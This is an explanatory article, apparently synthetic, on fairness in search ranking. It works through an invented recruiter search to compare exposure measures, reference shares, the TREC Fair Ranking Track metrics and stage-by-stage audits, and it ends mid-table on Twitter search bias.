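# Fairness in search ranking: measuring, tracing and correcting unequal exposure

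## How a search ranking shares out attention

Fairness in search ranking is a research field within information retrieval, the part of computer science concerned with finding things in large collections. It studies how search systems divide attention among the people, products, pages and opinions they list. Web search engines, online shops and job platforms rank their results, and searchers look mostly at the first few, so a place near the top can bring a reader, a sale or an interview. Researchers disagree about what would count as a fair division of attention, and they develop methods to measure and achieve it.

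For a long time, search engineers designed rankings only for the searcher. They followed the probability ranking principle, which dates from the 1970s and holds that sorting results by estimated probability of relevance serves the searcher best. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024), in *Fairness in Search Systems*, point out that early discussions of the principle already touched on unfair rankings without using the word "fairness". Most of the literature is much more recent. They count 7 papers on fair search for 2014 and 58 for 2021. Much of this work re-orders the results. Critics object that re-ordering corrects the results page but not the original causes of unequal attention. Judging either side requires some knowledge of what happens between a query and a click.

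### From a query to a page of results

In an invented example, a recruiter uses a job platform to fill an accountant's post. Of the people with profiles there, 100 are eligible, meaning that they meet the job's requirements, and 40 of those are women.

Those profiles are part of the platform's collection, and a search can return only what is in the collection. On the web, programs called crawlers build the collection by following links, which tends to favour pages that are already popular. On a job platform, the collection depends on who signs up and stays. Gaps in the collection can be large. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the job-placement service of Barcelona's city council and found nobody aged 55 or over in about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

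Next the recruiter writes a query for the job, using a few words and perhaps filters for place and experience. Two recruiters with the same vacancy can choose different words and so reach different people. At the agency in Barcelona, analysts choose the keywords without a standard vocabulary, and nobody records their choices.

The platform then narrows the collection with a fast but less accurate method, which matches words or compares stored numerical summaries of the texts. This step is called first-stage retrieval, and the items it selects form the candidate set. The most accurate ranking models are too slow for this step because they process the query together with one document at a time to estimate how well the two fit. Running such a model over a whole collection would take millions of computations while the user waits, as Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) explain in *Domain-specific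 Information Retrieval*. In the example, the candidate set holds 20 of the 100 eligible accountants, and 5 of the 20 are women.

The later steps cannot bring back the other 80, however good they are. We know that 100 people were eligible, 40 of them women, only because the example is invented. In real systems, hardly anyone knows who was left out. The software that the Barcelona agency uses returns the matching profiles and keeps no record of the rest, so the agency cannot tell whether the software leaves out some groups more often than others.

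A slower model then gives each member of the candidate set a relevance score, the system's estimate of how well that person matches the query. The score can reflect more than merit. According to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), LinkedIn's score combines how qualified a person seems with how likely they are to respond to the recruiter. A well-qualified person who seldom answers messages can therefore rank below a less qualified person who answers more often.

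This scoring step can improve the order of the results, but it cannot add articles that the initial search missed. In an experiment reported in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), 21 workshop participants tried two ranking methods on a copy of Wikipedia. For the query "famous doctor", plain keyword matching scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant articles come first. A model that scores meaning reached 1 by reordering the hundred articles that keyword matching had found. The participants also tried filters on the results page, which one of them compared to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

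Finally, the platform sorts the candidate set by score and shows it in pages of ten. In the accountant search, two women are on the first page, at ranks 7 and 10, and the other three are on the second. The recruiter opens some of the profiles, the platform logs those clicks, and its engineers use the logs to train the next version of the system. This training can do harm because people's clicks don't depend only on what they see in the profiles.

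### Position bias and the discount curve

Searchers look more at higher-placed results, regardless of quality, a tendency called position bias. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* bases its model of searchers on an eye-tracking study in which 36 student volunteers looked for the answers to ten queries. They usually looked at the top two results, clicked the first far more than any other, and read from the top down to about one result below their last click. This alone proves little, since a decent search engine puts the best results first and the students may have been right to click there. Shuffling the results helps separate the effect of position from that of quality. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) covers ten million article recommendations on two services, which shuffled a random part of them. The top place drew 53%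 more clicks on one service and 87% more on the other than it would have if position made no difference.

To calculate with position bias one needs a number for every rank. The usual choice is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives these weights for the first page:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

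The unrounded weights add up to 4.54, and the top place accounts for 22% of that total. The weights fall steeply at first and then level off, dropping by 0.37 from first to second place but by only about 0.01 from ninth to tenth. Fairness researchers took these weights from discounted cumulative gain, an older measure of how useful a ranking is to the searcher, which multiplies each result's value by the weight for its place.

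An item's exposure is the chance that a searcher looks at it, approximated by the weight of its position in the ranking. A group's exposure is the sum over its members. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) describe exposure as the scarce resource that ranking systems allocate, and use a small example to show how sorting by relevance can magnify a slight difference. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts the men in the first three places, giving them an average exposure of 0.71, compared with 0.39 for the women. Singh and Joachims put the women's loss at 30%, which seems to be the rounded difference between those two averages. The relative loss is about 45%, while the groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03. A score of 0.77 here means that 77% of employers would find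 the applicant relevant. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the 3% of employers who account for the gap might simply be prejudiced, but they set that problem aside.

Position bias also distorts click logs. A common model of browsing, the examination hypothesis, treats the chance of a click as the chance that someone examines the position, multiplied by the relevance of the result there. Under the weights above, an accountant at rank 1 would get about three and a half times as many clicks as an equally relevant one at rank 10. If engineers then treat clicks as a measure of quality, the next model will score the top accountant higher, and the gap will grow. A missing click is also ambiguous, because the recruiter may have rejected the profile or never seen it.

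The weights in this calculation come from a model of attention, not from observing recruiters. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, note that the logarithm can have other bases. Changing the base multiplies every weight by the same factor, so each group's share stays the same. The shape of the curve matters much more. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines position bias as the fraction of users who examine a given position, and lists ways to measure it for a particular system, including eye-tracking and experiments that swap results between positions. Measuring attention directly takes a lot of work. For *AdSight* (2025), a study of attention to advertisements on Google results pages, researchers recorded 2,776 trials with an eye tracker that took 150 readings a second.

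Such measurements would not yield one curve for everybody. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) reports that position bias varies with the kind of information people want. Verberne and colleagues add that it is weaker among professionals who must not miss anything, such as patent searchers, because they keep reading past the first page. But a survey that Verberne and colleagues cite found that recruiters, who are also professionals, care more about getting good results than about getting all of them, so it is hard to say how strong position bias would be among them. Attention to one result may also depend on its neighbours. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) tries to handle this complication by avoiding rankings whose exposure is unknown.

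A careful analyst can try several attention curves. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) did this with 412 long result lists from a résumé search engine, using nine settings that ranged from a recruiter who views a tenth of the results on average to one who views half. Under every setting, the rankings under-represented women more often than men, though the size of the difference may depend on the curve.

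### Who can lose by a ranking

Providers, the field's term for the people and organisations behind the ranked items, have the most obvious stake in the ranking. They include job candidates, sellers, authors and landlords. A low place can lose them an interview or a booking, and they will rarely find out why.

Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, running 78 queries between December 2024 and May 2025 and collecting rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They focused on specific queries for which they could retrieve the full list of results. In nearly all of these, women held a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the full list. The gap had almost disappeared somewhere between ranks 75 and 100. LinkedIn shows 25 candidates per page, so women were underrepresented where recruiters look most, even though LinkedIn reported in 2019 that it re-orders these results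 by gender to prevent such gaps. The auditors also repeated queries over several days and found that the fraction of women who dropped out of the top 25 or top 50 was about 0.07 higher than the fraction of men.

The auditors worked from outside, without LinkedIn's knowledge. Their inexpensive recruiter account showed only people within three steps of its holder's network, and they had to infer gender, mostly from first names. When they checked 5,700 profiles by hand, the inferred gender matched the hand-checked label 95% of the time. Their measure compares the top of the list with the whole list, so it leaves out women whom first-stage retrieval never returned.

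Searchers can lose as well. An employer may pass over good candidates on page two, and someone with a medical question may believe a bad answer because it came first. In their workshops, Rezk and colleagues planted a few words in the Wikipedia biography of Helen Keaney, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five for "Tylenol", the painkiller. Participants had by then come to trust the ranking model. They accepted the results as genuine at first, and grew suspicious of the biography only after repeated prompting.

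Search results also matter to the people they depict or describe, who may not know that a search took place. In an election, for example, both candidates and voters have a stake in the results. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2025) examined what Google returned about candidates in the weeks before the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Text searches gave priority to media sources, but less so for women politicians. Image searches disproportionately showed women with stereotypically pleasant expressions, especially women on the right.

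Unequal exposure can also harm a whole group's reputation. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb and other sources. Women appeared younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. The gap was widest in prestigious jobs such as doctor and chief executive, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. Because the material came from so many sources, ranking is unlikely to be the only cause, but a search engine that puts such pictures first will spread the impression further.

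### Three figures for one search

On the recruiter's first page, the two women at ranks 7 and 10 have weights of 0.33 and 0.29. Their combined weight is 0.62 out of the page's total of 4.54, so they get 13.7% of the exposure.

Women were 40% of the eligible accountants and 25% of the candidate set. These percentages and the 13.7% figure are all correct, and they describe the same search at different points. Which one should a fairness rule use?

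## Choosing what counts as fair and measuring it

Whoever writes a fairness rule has to decide whom it protects, whether it applies to groups or individuals, whether each search must be fair by itself or only many searches taken together, and what share of the places or attention the platform owes each group. This last choice is called the reference share, and in the accountant search, whether the ranking counts as fair depends on it.

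### People, groups and runs of searches

Most rules in this field protect providers. Engineers account for the searcher's interest with a separate measure of relevance, which they try to keep high while meeting the rule.

A group rule compares totals or averages, which can hide unequal exposure within a group. When Singh and Joachims balanced exposure between the men and the women among their six job seekers, it still fell steeply from one man to the next, the pattern they had called unfair between the sexes. They suggest adding rules for race, disability and other attributes, down to groups of one person if necessary. A rule for individuals requires the system to treat similar people similarly, but researchers disagree on how to measure similarity. The two approaches can support each other. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What's in a Query* that, for one family of measures,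 unfairness to a group never exceeds unfairness to the worst-treated individual.

A single ranking cannot treat ten equally good accountants equally, because the first place has a weight of 1.00 and the tenth 0.29. A platform can treat them more equally by changing the order between searches. Stochastic ranking means drawing each order from a probability distribution, and amortised fairness means judging the fairness of a series of rankings together. The series can repeat one query or include many different ones. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, prefer repeating one query. A system that balances exposure across different queries might make up for an auditor's lost exposure with a high place in a search for payroll clerks, which helps neither the auditor nor the recruiter.

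Adding up exposure across queries also assumes that attention is always welcome. Suppose that two equally relevant accountants each come first in one search, one for recommended accountants and the other for accountants under investigation for fraud. Their total exposure is the same, so an amortised measure would count the result as fair. Balagopalan and colleagues show that ignoring a query's polarity, meaning whether a high place is good or bad for the person in it, can make rankings appear fairer than they are, a risk they call fairwashing. They adapt both their own and older measures to account for polarity, but this requires a person or a model to label the polarity of every query.

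### Proportional representation and the reference share

The simplest goal is proportional representation. Among the first k results, a group should hold about its reference share of the places:

(group's items in the top k) ÷ k ≈ reference share

Engineers enforce this with a representation constraint, a rule that sets the minimum or maximum number of a group's items in the top k. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) proposed such a rule for LinkedIn's recruiter search tool. The minimum is the reference share times k, rounded down, and the maximum is that product rounded up.

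The moral idea is that a group's visibility in the results should match its share of some population, but this leaves open which population to use. Geyik and colleagues write that the share can come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. For the accountants, if the reference is 40%, the women's share of eligible people, the platform is answerable for the women who dropped out during first-stage retrieval. Using 25%, their share of the candidate set, takes the retrieved candidates as given and tests only the final ordering. Behzad and colleagues' audit of LinkedIn used a reference close to this, comparing the first page with the full list of results. Someone who considers the shortage of eligible women itself unjust could argue for 50%.

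The usual measure of representation is Skew@k:

Skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ reference share)

Zero means the group has exactly its reference share, and a negative value means it has less. The logarithm puts half and double the reference share equally far from zero, at −0.69 and 0.69. (Geyik and colleagues print ln 0.5 as about −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm of 0.5.) Women hold two of the first ten places in the accountant search, or 20%. Their Skew@10 is ln(20/40) = ln 0.5 = −0.69 against the eligible accountants and ln(20/25) = ln 0.8 = −0.22 against the candidate set.

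| Reference share for women | Least number of women in the top ten | Skew@10, women | Skew@10, men | NDKL, first page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal shares) | 5 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 40% (eligible accountants) | 4 | −0.69 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 25% (candidate set) | 2 | −0.22 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The top ten is two women short if the reference is 40%, but it has as many women as the rule requires if the reference is 25%. A small negative skew remains in the second case only because 25% of ten is 2.5, which is not a whole number of people. An auditor and a platform using different references could therefore both compute Skew@10 correctly for this search and publish opposite conclusions. With the 25% reference, the women's skew over all 20 results is zero in any order, because the list and the reference consist of the same 20 people.

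Skew@10 would not change if the two women moved up to first and second place. Zehlike and colleagues therefore distinguish between proportional representation in the top k as a whole and in every shorter list counted from the top. This difference matters when an employer interviews people in ranked order. With a 25% reference, the accountant page has enough women in the top 10 but too few in the top 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Geyik and colleagues want their rule to hold at every rank, so the page fails it even against the lower reference share.

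To judge all ranks with one number, they use NDKL, short for normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence. KL-divergence measures how far one set of shares lies from another. For each group one multiplies its actual share by ln(actual share ÷ reference share), and then adds up the results. NDKL computes this for the top 1, the top 2 and so on, and takes a weighted average in which early ranks count most:

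NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ KL(shares in the top i, reference shares) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

Z is the sum of the weights, which is 4.54 for a page of ten. The accountant page has an NDKL of 0.42 against the 40% reference and 0.22 against the 25% one.

Geyik and colleagues point out that NDKL is hard to interpret and can give the same value whichever group is disadvantaged. It can also never reach zero, because the first place holds only one person and the shares there are always 100% and 0%. If the reference share of women is 25%, the first term is 0.29 when a man holds the top place and 1.39 when a woman does. A platform that tuned its results to minimise NDKL would therefore seldom put a woman first.

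### Dividing attention by head or by merit

The two women's 20% of the places brought them 13.7% of the page's exposure. A rule about how to divide exposure is an exposure constraint, and the plainest one requires equal group exposure:

average exposure of the women = average exposure of the men

Dividing the left side by the right gives the group exposure ratio, which is 1 when the groups have equal average exposure. Like a reference share, the average depends on which population is counted. Among the ten people on the first page, the women average 0.31 and the men 0.49, a ratio of 0.63. If we average over the whole candidate set and give everyone on the second page zero, the ratio drops to 0.48. Over all 100 eligible accountants, it is 0.24. Singh and Joachims average over the items being ranked, so people missed by retrieval don't affect their result.

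Equal group exposure treats attention as an opportunity that groups should share in proportion to their size, regardless of how relevant the system rates their members. This can make a ranking less useful to employers. Singh and Joachims give a version of their example in which the three men have scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The rule produces the same ranking as before, but now roughly every second person in it is someone hardly any employer wants. Whether this counts against the rule depends on where the low scores come from. Someone who believes they reflect prejudice will want a rule that ignores them.

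Other rules tie exposure to merit. Exposure in proportion to relevance requires

average exposure of the women ÷ average relevance of the women = average exposure of the men ÷ average relevance of the men

Singh and Joachims divide one side of the equation by the other and call the result the disparate treatment ratio. For six job seekers with almost equal scores, sorted in the usual way, the ratio is about 1.75, meaning the men get 75% more exposure per point of relevance than the women. This rule suits the view that people earn attention, and that a slight advantage should earn a slightly larger share.

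A system can sort candidates if it knows only who is better, but to divide exposure in proportion to relevance, it needs scores that work as amounts, so that someone with 0.8 deserves twice the attention of someone with 0.4. The scores must also be free of bias between the groups. Suppose that the 15 men in the accountants' candidate set average 0.80 and the five women 0.76. The women are then due 24% of the exposure, and the 13.7% they receive is far too little. If training on past clicks had pushed the women's average down to 0.40, their due share would fall to 14%, and the same page would look almost perfectly fair. Singh and Joachims assume in their analysis that the true relevance is known, but acknowledge that in practice systems estimate it, often from biased clicks.

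They also consider a rule based on results instead of attention, under which each group's expected clicks should be proportional to its relevance. Under the examination hypothesis, expected clicks equal exposure times relevance. Applied to individuals, the rule therefore has the strange consequence that everyone must have the same exposure, which they say would mean ranking people at random.

### Equal exposure for equally relevant items

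Diaz and colleagues start from the narrower principle that, for a given information need, items of the same relevance should receive equal exposure on average over repeated searches. The moral idea is that like cases deserve like treatment. To apply the principle, a system needs only grades of relevance, such as "relevant" and "not relevant", not exact amounts.

The principle leads to a target for every item. Diaz and colleagues imagine an ideal system that always puts higher grades above lower ones and shuffles the items within each grade. An item's target is then the average weight of the places that its grade occupies:

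target exposure = (sum of the weights of the grade's places) ÷ (number of items in the grade)

If all ten accountants on the first page are equally relevant, each has a target exposure of 4.54 ÷ 10 = 0.45. Under a fixed order, one of them gets 1.00 every time and another gets 0.29. Any fixed ranking violates the principle whenever two items have the same grade, so a system has to vary its order to satisfy it.

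The failure is measured by the sum of the squared differences between each item's actual and target exposure. This sum splits into two informative parts and a constant. Expected-exposure disparity is the sum of the squared exposures, so it grows as attention concentrates on a few items. Expected-exposure relevance multiplies each item's exposure by its target and adds up the products, so it is high when attention goes to relevant items. For the ten accountants, disparity is 2.49 under the fixed order and 2.06 if the platform shuffles them at every search, which is the lowest value possible for that page. Shuffling the platform's entire collection would lower disparity much further but make the search useless, so Diaz and colleagues plot the two parts against each other and compare systems by the area under the curve. To measure groups instead of items, they add up the exposure of each group's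 members.

How finely the system grades relevance can matter more than the fairness principle itself. In Singh and Joachims' original example, six job seekers have relevance scores from 0.80 down to 0.75. If those scores all count as one grade, the ideal system ranks the six in random order, and men and women each get an average exposure of 0.55. If each score is its own grade, the ideal system sorts by score, which gives men an average of 0.71 and women 0.39 and still satisfies the principle exactly. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that an underrepresented group will get too little exposure when its grades run lower, and they suggest a different target for such cases.

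The measured exposure also depends on the attention curve. In their experiments, Diaz and colleagues assume that half of the searchers who reach one result go on to the next. Under that assumption, the two women on the accountant page would get less than 1% of its exposure instead of 13.7%.

### Varied results and fair results

Search engineers tried to make results varied long before fairness became a topic. A recruiter who types "accountant" may want a tax specialist or an auditor, so a page with some of each is likely to be useful, but all ten people on it could be men. Singh and Joachims stress that diversified ranking still serves only the searcher, by better accounting for what they might want, whereas a fairness rule gives rights to the people in the list. A fair page can also lack variety if it shows men and women with nearly identical careers.

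Diversity and fairness measures are much closer in their mathematics than in their motives. Diaz and colleagues show that when topics are treated as groups, a common measure of topical diversity is, up to scaling, the relevance part of an exposure-based fairness measure, without the disparity part. Zehlike and colleagues treat coverage of several groups as a technical notion that can serve various fairness goals, and hold that fairness itself always involves values and context.

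In some searches the two purposes overlap. In *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020) take the query "Should zoos exist?" and treat a viewpoint, such as opposition to zoos, as the group to protect. Treating the pages that express it fairly also helps readers, whose opinions can shift with the order of the results. Image searches raise another concern, because someone who searches for pictures of chief executives may take the results as a sample of the world. Singh and Joachims suggest that such a searcher expects about the true proportion of women. If accuracy is the goal, the reference share is the actual share of women among chief executives, however low. A platform that wants to encourage girls to aim for the job would have to choose a different share.

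### Where the metrics disagree

In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) complained that practitioners had little guidance on which of the many measures to use. They rewrote several of these measures in a common notation and compared them on search and recommendation data.

Some disagreements come from the choice of reference share. Das and Lease (2019), in *A Conceptual Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Search*, re-scored 129 systems from an old news-search contest for how evenly they covered four news sources, and 104 from a blog-search contest for how evenly they covered four kinds of opinion. The more accurate systems tended to be less fair when the target was equal shares, but accuracy and fairness were more closely aligned when the target was the collection's own shares, because a system that finds relevant documents will roughly reproduce the mix in the collection.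 Under either target, the order of the systems by fairness was almost unrelated to their order by accuracy, with Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) between −0.08 and 0.04. News sources are a poor stand-in for people with a claim to fair treatment, and Das and Lease say that purpose-made data would be better.

Metrics can still disagree when the fairness target is fixed. Draws and colleagues generated artificial rankings of 700 documents with known amounts of bias. Every metric they tried could distinguish more biased rankings from less biased ones, but which metric was most sensitive depended on the number of viewpoints, how many documents held the disadvantaged view and how severe the bias was. *FAIR* (2021) introduced a metric of the same name that combines usefulness and fairness in one score, and reports that it differs most from older measures at the top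 ranks.

Pairwise measures count the pairs in which an item from one group ranks below a less relevant item from the other. In *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023) interpret this count as the resentment providers feel when they see less relevant competitors ranked above them. The standard versions treat a wrong order at ranks 1 and 2 like one at ranks 91 and 92, and they ignore ties, so a platform could settle every tie in favour of men without affecting the score. Fabris and colleagues correct both problems, but their measure still captures something other than exposure. In their experiments, a change in favour of one group could greatly improve the division of exposure while causing little resentment in the other. In the accountant search, the platform sorts by its own scores. If those scores also define relevance, a standard pairwise measure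 counts no misordered pairs, even though the women still have only 13.7% of the exposure.

Fairness measures can also apply to a whole collection without dividing it into groups. A document's retrievability reflects how often and how high it appears in results for a very large set of queries. Researchers summarise how unevenly retrievability is distributed with the Gini coefficient, also used to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all documents are equally retrievable and approaches 1 when retrievability is concentrated in a few. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) object that some documents answer more questions than others, so an accurate system will look unfair. They sorted about 101,000 queries from Bing's logs into 5,000 topics and computed a Gini coefficient for each topic.

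| Retrieval method | Gini, whole collection | Gini, average topic | Gini, worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.741 |
| BM25, then Mono-T5 re-ranking | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.712 |
| SPLADE (learned keyword weights) | 0.395 | 0.306 | 0.580 |
| TCT-ColBERT (comparison by meaning) | 0.399 | 0.297 | 0.542 |

SPLADE is the fairest method over the whole collection but the least fair in the average topic. BM25 followed by Mono-T5 is the fairest in the average topic, and TCT-ColBERT is the fairest when each method is judged by its worst topic. The gaps between the topic averages are small, and the standard significance tests do not apply to figures of this type. The order of the methods also changes with the number of topics and how queries are grouped. The experiment therefore supports Chang and colleagues' objection to a single collection-wide figure more strongly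 than it supports calling any one method the fairest.

### The TREC Fair Ranking Track

To compare systems on the same task, researchers set up a fair-ranking competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests organised by the US standards institute NIST. The organisers supply documents and queries, then score the rankings that teams submit.

| Year | Collection | What teams submitted | Groups used for scoring | Fairness measure |
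|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Academic abstracts from Semantic Scholar | New orders for short lists of results | Authors by economic level of their country, and by citation record | Exposure share against relevance share |
| 2020 | Same source | 100 rankings per query, from given lists or the whole collection | Authors by economic level of their country | Expected exposure |
| 2021 | English Wikipedia | One list of 1,000 articles, or 100 lists of 50 | World region and gender of the subject | AWRF, or expected exposure |
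| 2022 | English Wikipedia | One list of 500 articles, or 100 lists of 20 | Nine attributes | AWRF, or expected exposure |

In the first two years of the TREC Fair Ranking Track, the organisers kept the groups secret until the teams had submitted, because they wanted systems that would be fair under any definition. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) reports, however, that the order of the systems by unfairness changed when the organisers switched from groups based on countries to groups based on citation records. A system that shuffled the results at random did well on fairness and worst on relevance. The organisers counted an article as relevant if anyone had clicked on it, but they conceded that people may click on an article because it comes from famous authors or institutions, which is the influence they were trying to counteract.

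In *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2021) report that 23 of the 28 submissions re-ordered given lists and five searched the collection. The best entries all changed the order of results when a query was repeated, and all used outside data. Their scores came more from low disparity than from high relevance.

The track then moved to Wikipedia, where volunteers organise their work in topic groups called WikiProjects. The task was to find articles that needed improvement. An article that editors never see will stay poor, so exposure to editors affects how well Wikipedia covers women or particular parts of the world. One version required a single work list for a project's coordinator. In the other, each editor who repeated the search could receive a different list.

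The organisers had to choose a reference share. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) explain that copying the mix of existing relevant articles would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, while equal exposure would ignore real differences in relevance. Nobody has data on what the mix would be without those biases. The organisers averaged each group's share of the relevant articles with its share of the world's population, using equal shares instead of population shares for gender. For the accountants, this would give another reference share for the same search, (40% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 45%. The organisers call this a compromise and give no reason for weighting the two halves equally.

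They scored single lists with attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF):

AWRF = 1 − (Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' shares of exposure and their target shares)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version of the KL-divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. The track's attention curve gives the first two places equal weight, which lowers the women's share of the accountant page to 12.5%. Against the target of 45%, AWRF is about 0.90, which seems good even though women get little more than a quarter of the exposure they are due.

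The final score multiplies AWRF by nDCG, which is discounted cumulative gain divided by the highest value attainable for that query. A system needs both fairness and relevance to score well, but whichever varies more between systems will decide the contest. In 2021 the winner had an AWRF of 0.83 and an nDCG of 0.21, while an entry with a slightly higher nDCG but an AWRF of 0.66 finished fifth.

The following year the organisers scored nine attributes at once, including the article's age, its popularity and the first letter of its title, since editors often work through lists alphabetically. These attributes produced more than 11 million combinations of groups. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) lists 27 entries for the single-list task, with fairness scores (AWRF) between 0.44 and 0.52 and accuracy scores (nDCG) between 0.52 and 0.72.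 Because accuracy varied more, it had the most influence on the final order. The winner was less fair than the runner-up, whose name indicates that it ranked by relevance only.

The benchmark is still in use. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) applies the Wikipedia data and the combined score to compare re-ranking models that reason step by step with models that do not.

The organisers noted that the 2019 test could miss unfairness in the original search results. Each list held at most the articles that Semantic Scholar had shown in its first six places, so if the search engine had left out authors from poorer countries, reordering the list could not bring them back. From 2021 on, teams searched the whole collection. But AWRF measures only the final list, so a low score does not show whether retrieval or the final ordering caused it.

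## Finding the stage at which a gap arises

An auditor finds where a group loses exposure by counting the group at every stage: in the collection, the candidate set, the ranked results, and the clicks that engineers use to train the next model.

### Dividing the gap in the accountant search

| Point in the search | Women's share | Change from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people in the collection | 40% | |
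| Candidate set | 25% | −15 points |
| Places on the first page | 20% | −5 points |
| Exposure on the first page | 13.7% | −6.3 points |

Women lose about 26 points between eligibility and exposure, 15 at retrieval and 11 at ranking. The ranking loss arises because only two of the five women in the candidate set reach the first page, and both appear in its lower half.

These figures show where the women's share fell but not why, and they depend on how the auditor measures the loss and how far they assume the recruiter reads. Retrieval lowers the share by more percentage points than ranking does, but ranking lowers it by a larger proportion, cutting 45% of what remains after retrieval has cut 37.5%. If the recruiter reads both pages, and the attention weights continue down the second, women get 19% to 20% of the exposure and the loss at ranking shrinks to 5 or 6 points.

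The size of a loss also doesn't predict how much repairing it would gain. If the platform repaired only the ranking, so that women's exposure matched their 25% of the candidate set, they would gain 11 points. If it repaired only retrieval, so that the candidate set held eight women instead of five, and the ranking still cut their share by 45%, they would get about 22% of the exposure. That is a gain of 8 points from repairing a 15-point loss. Repairing both would gain 26 points, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

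A gap in a single search can also arise by chance. If the platform drew 20 people at random from the 100, it would get five or fewer women about one time in ten. If it then put this candidate set in random order, the women would receive 13.7% of the first page's exposure or less about one time in six. An auditor therefore needs many searches. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues for using hypothesis tests instead of single figures and fixed thresholds, because apparent gaps in small groups are often noise and a fixed threshold can miss real gaps in large groups.

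A loss that recurs over thousands of searches can still have several causes. The retrieval model may react to women's names, recruiters may choose keywords that men use more often, or women may describe the same work in fewer words. Ferrara describes a test called CONDOR, designed for rankings whose scoring formula is secret. The auditor first removes the part of both the ranking and the group labels that job-relevant features can explain. If the remainders are still associated, the ranking depends on group membership in a way that those features do not explain. But someone has to decide which features are legitimate. If the auditor accepts years of unbroken employment as legitimate, any loss due to career breaks will count as justified.

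The 40% at the top of the table has the same weakness, because it counts only people who have profiles and meet the job's requirements. If half the accountants in the region are women, their share had already dropped by another 10 percentage points before the search began, perhaps because fewer women signed up or because the requirements ruled out people who had taken time off. The search logs don't record these people, so an auditor has to compare the collection with outside data. Researchers do audit collections separately from ranking systems, and Rezk and colleagues cite work on RealNews, a collection of articles from about 5,000 news domains that developers use to train language models.

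### Input bias and ranking bias on Twitter

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, did this kind of accounting on a real search engine. They studied political searches on Twitter and defined

output bias = input bias + ranking bias

Each tweet has a score between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic). Input bias is the average score of all tweets that match the query, which is what a user would see on average if Twitter picked matching tweets at random. Output bias is the average of 20 average scores, which cover the top result, the top two, the top three and so on down to the top 20. This gives the first tweet 18% of the total weight and the twentieth only 0.25%. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias, so input bias and ranking bias add up to output bias by definition.

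Each tweet's score is based on who posted it, not on its wording. Kulshrestha and colleagues inferred each user's interests from the accounts they followed, then compared those interests with those of 865 users whom others had listed as Democrats and 1,348 listed as Republicans. Among the people it could score, the method identified the party of about 92% of US senators and 86% of ordinary users who stated their politics in their profiles.

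The researchers ran 25 queries every ten minutes during a week in December 2015 that included one Republican and one Democratic primary debate, and saved the first 20 results each time. The queries were the names of 17 candidates and eight phrases or hashtags about the debates. The researchers also collected the input to the search, more than 8.2 million matching tweets from 1.88 million users.

| Query | Output bias | Input bias | Ranking bias |
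|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Donald Trump | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Jeb Bush | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.40 |
| Average of 14 Republican candidates | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| "rep debate" | 0.31 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| "republican debate" | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

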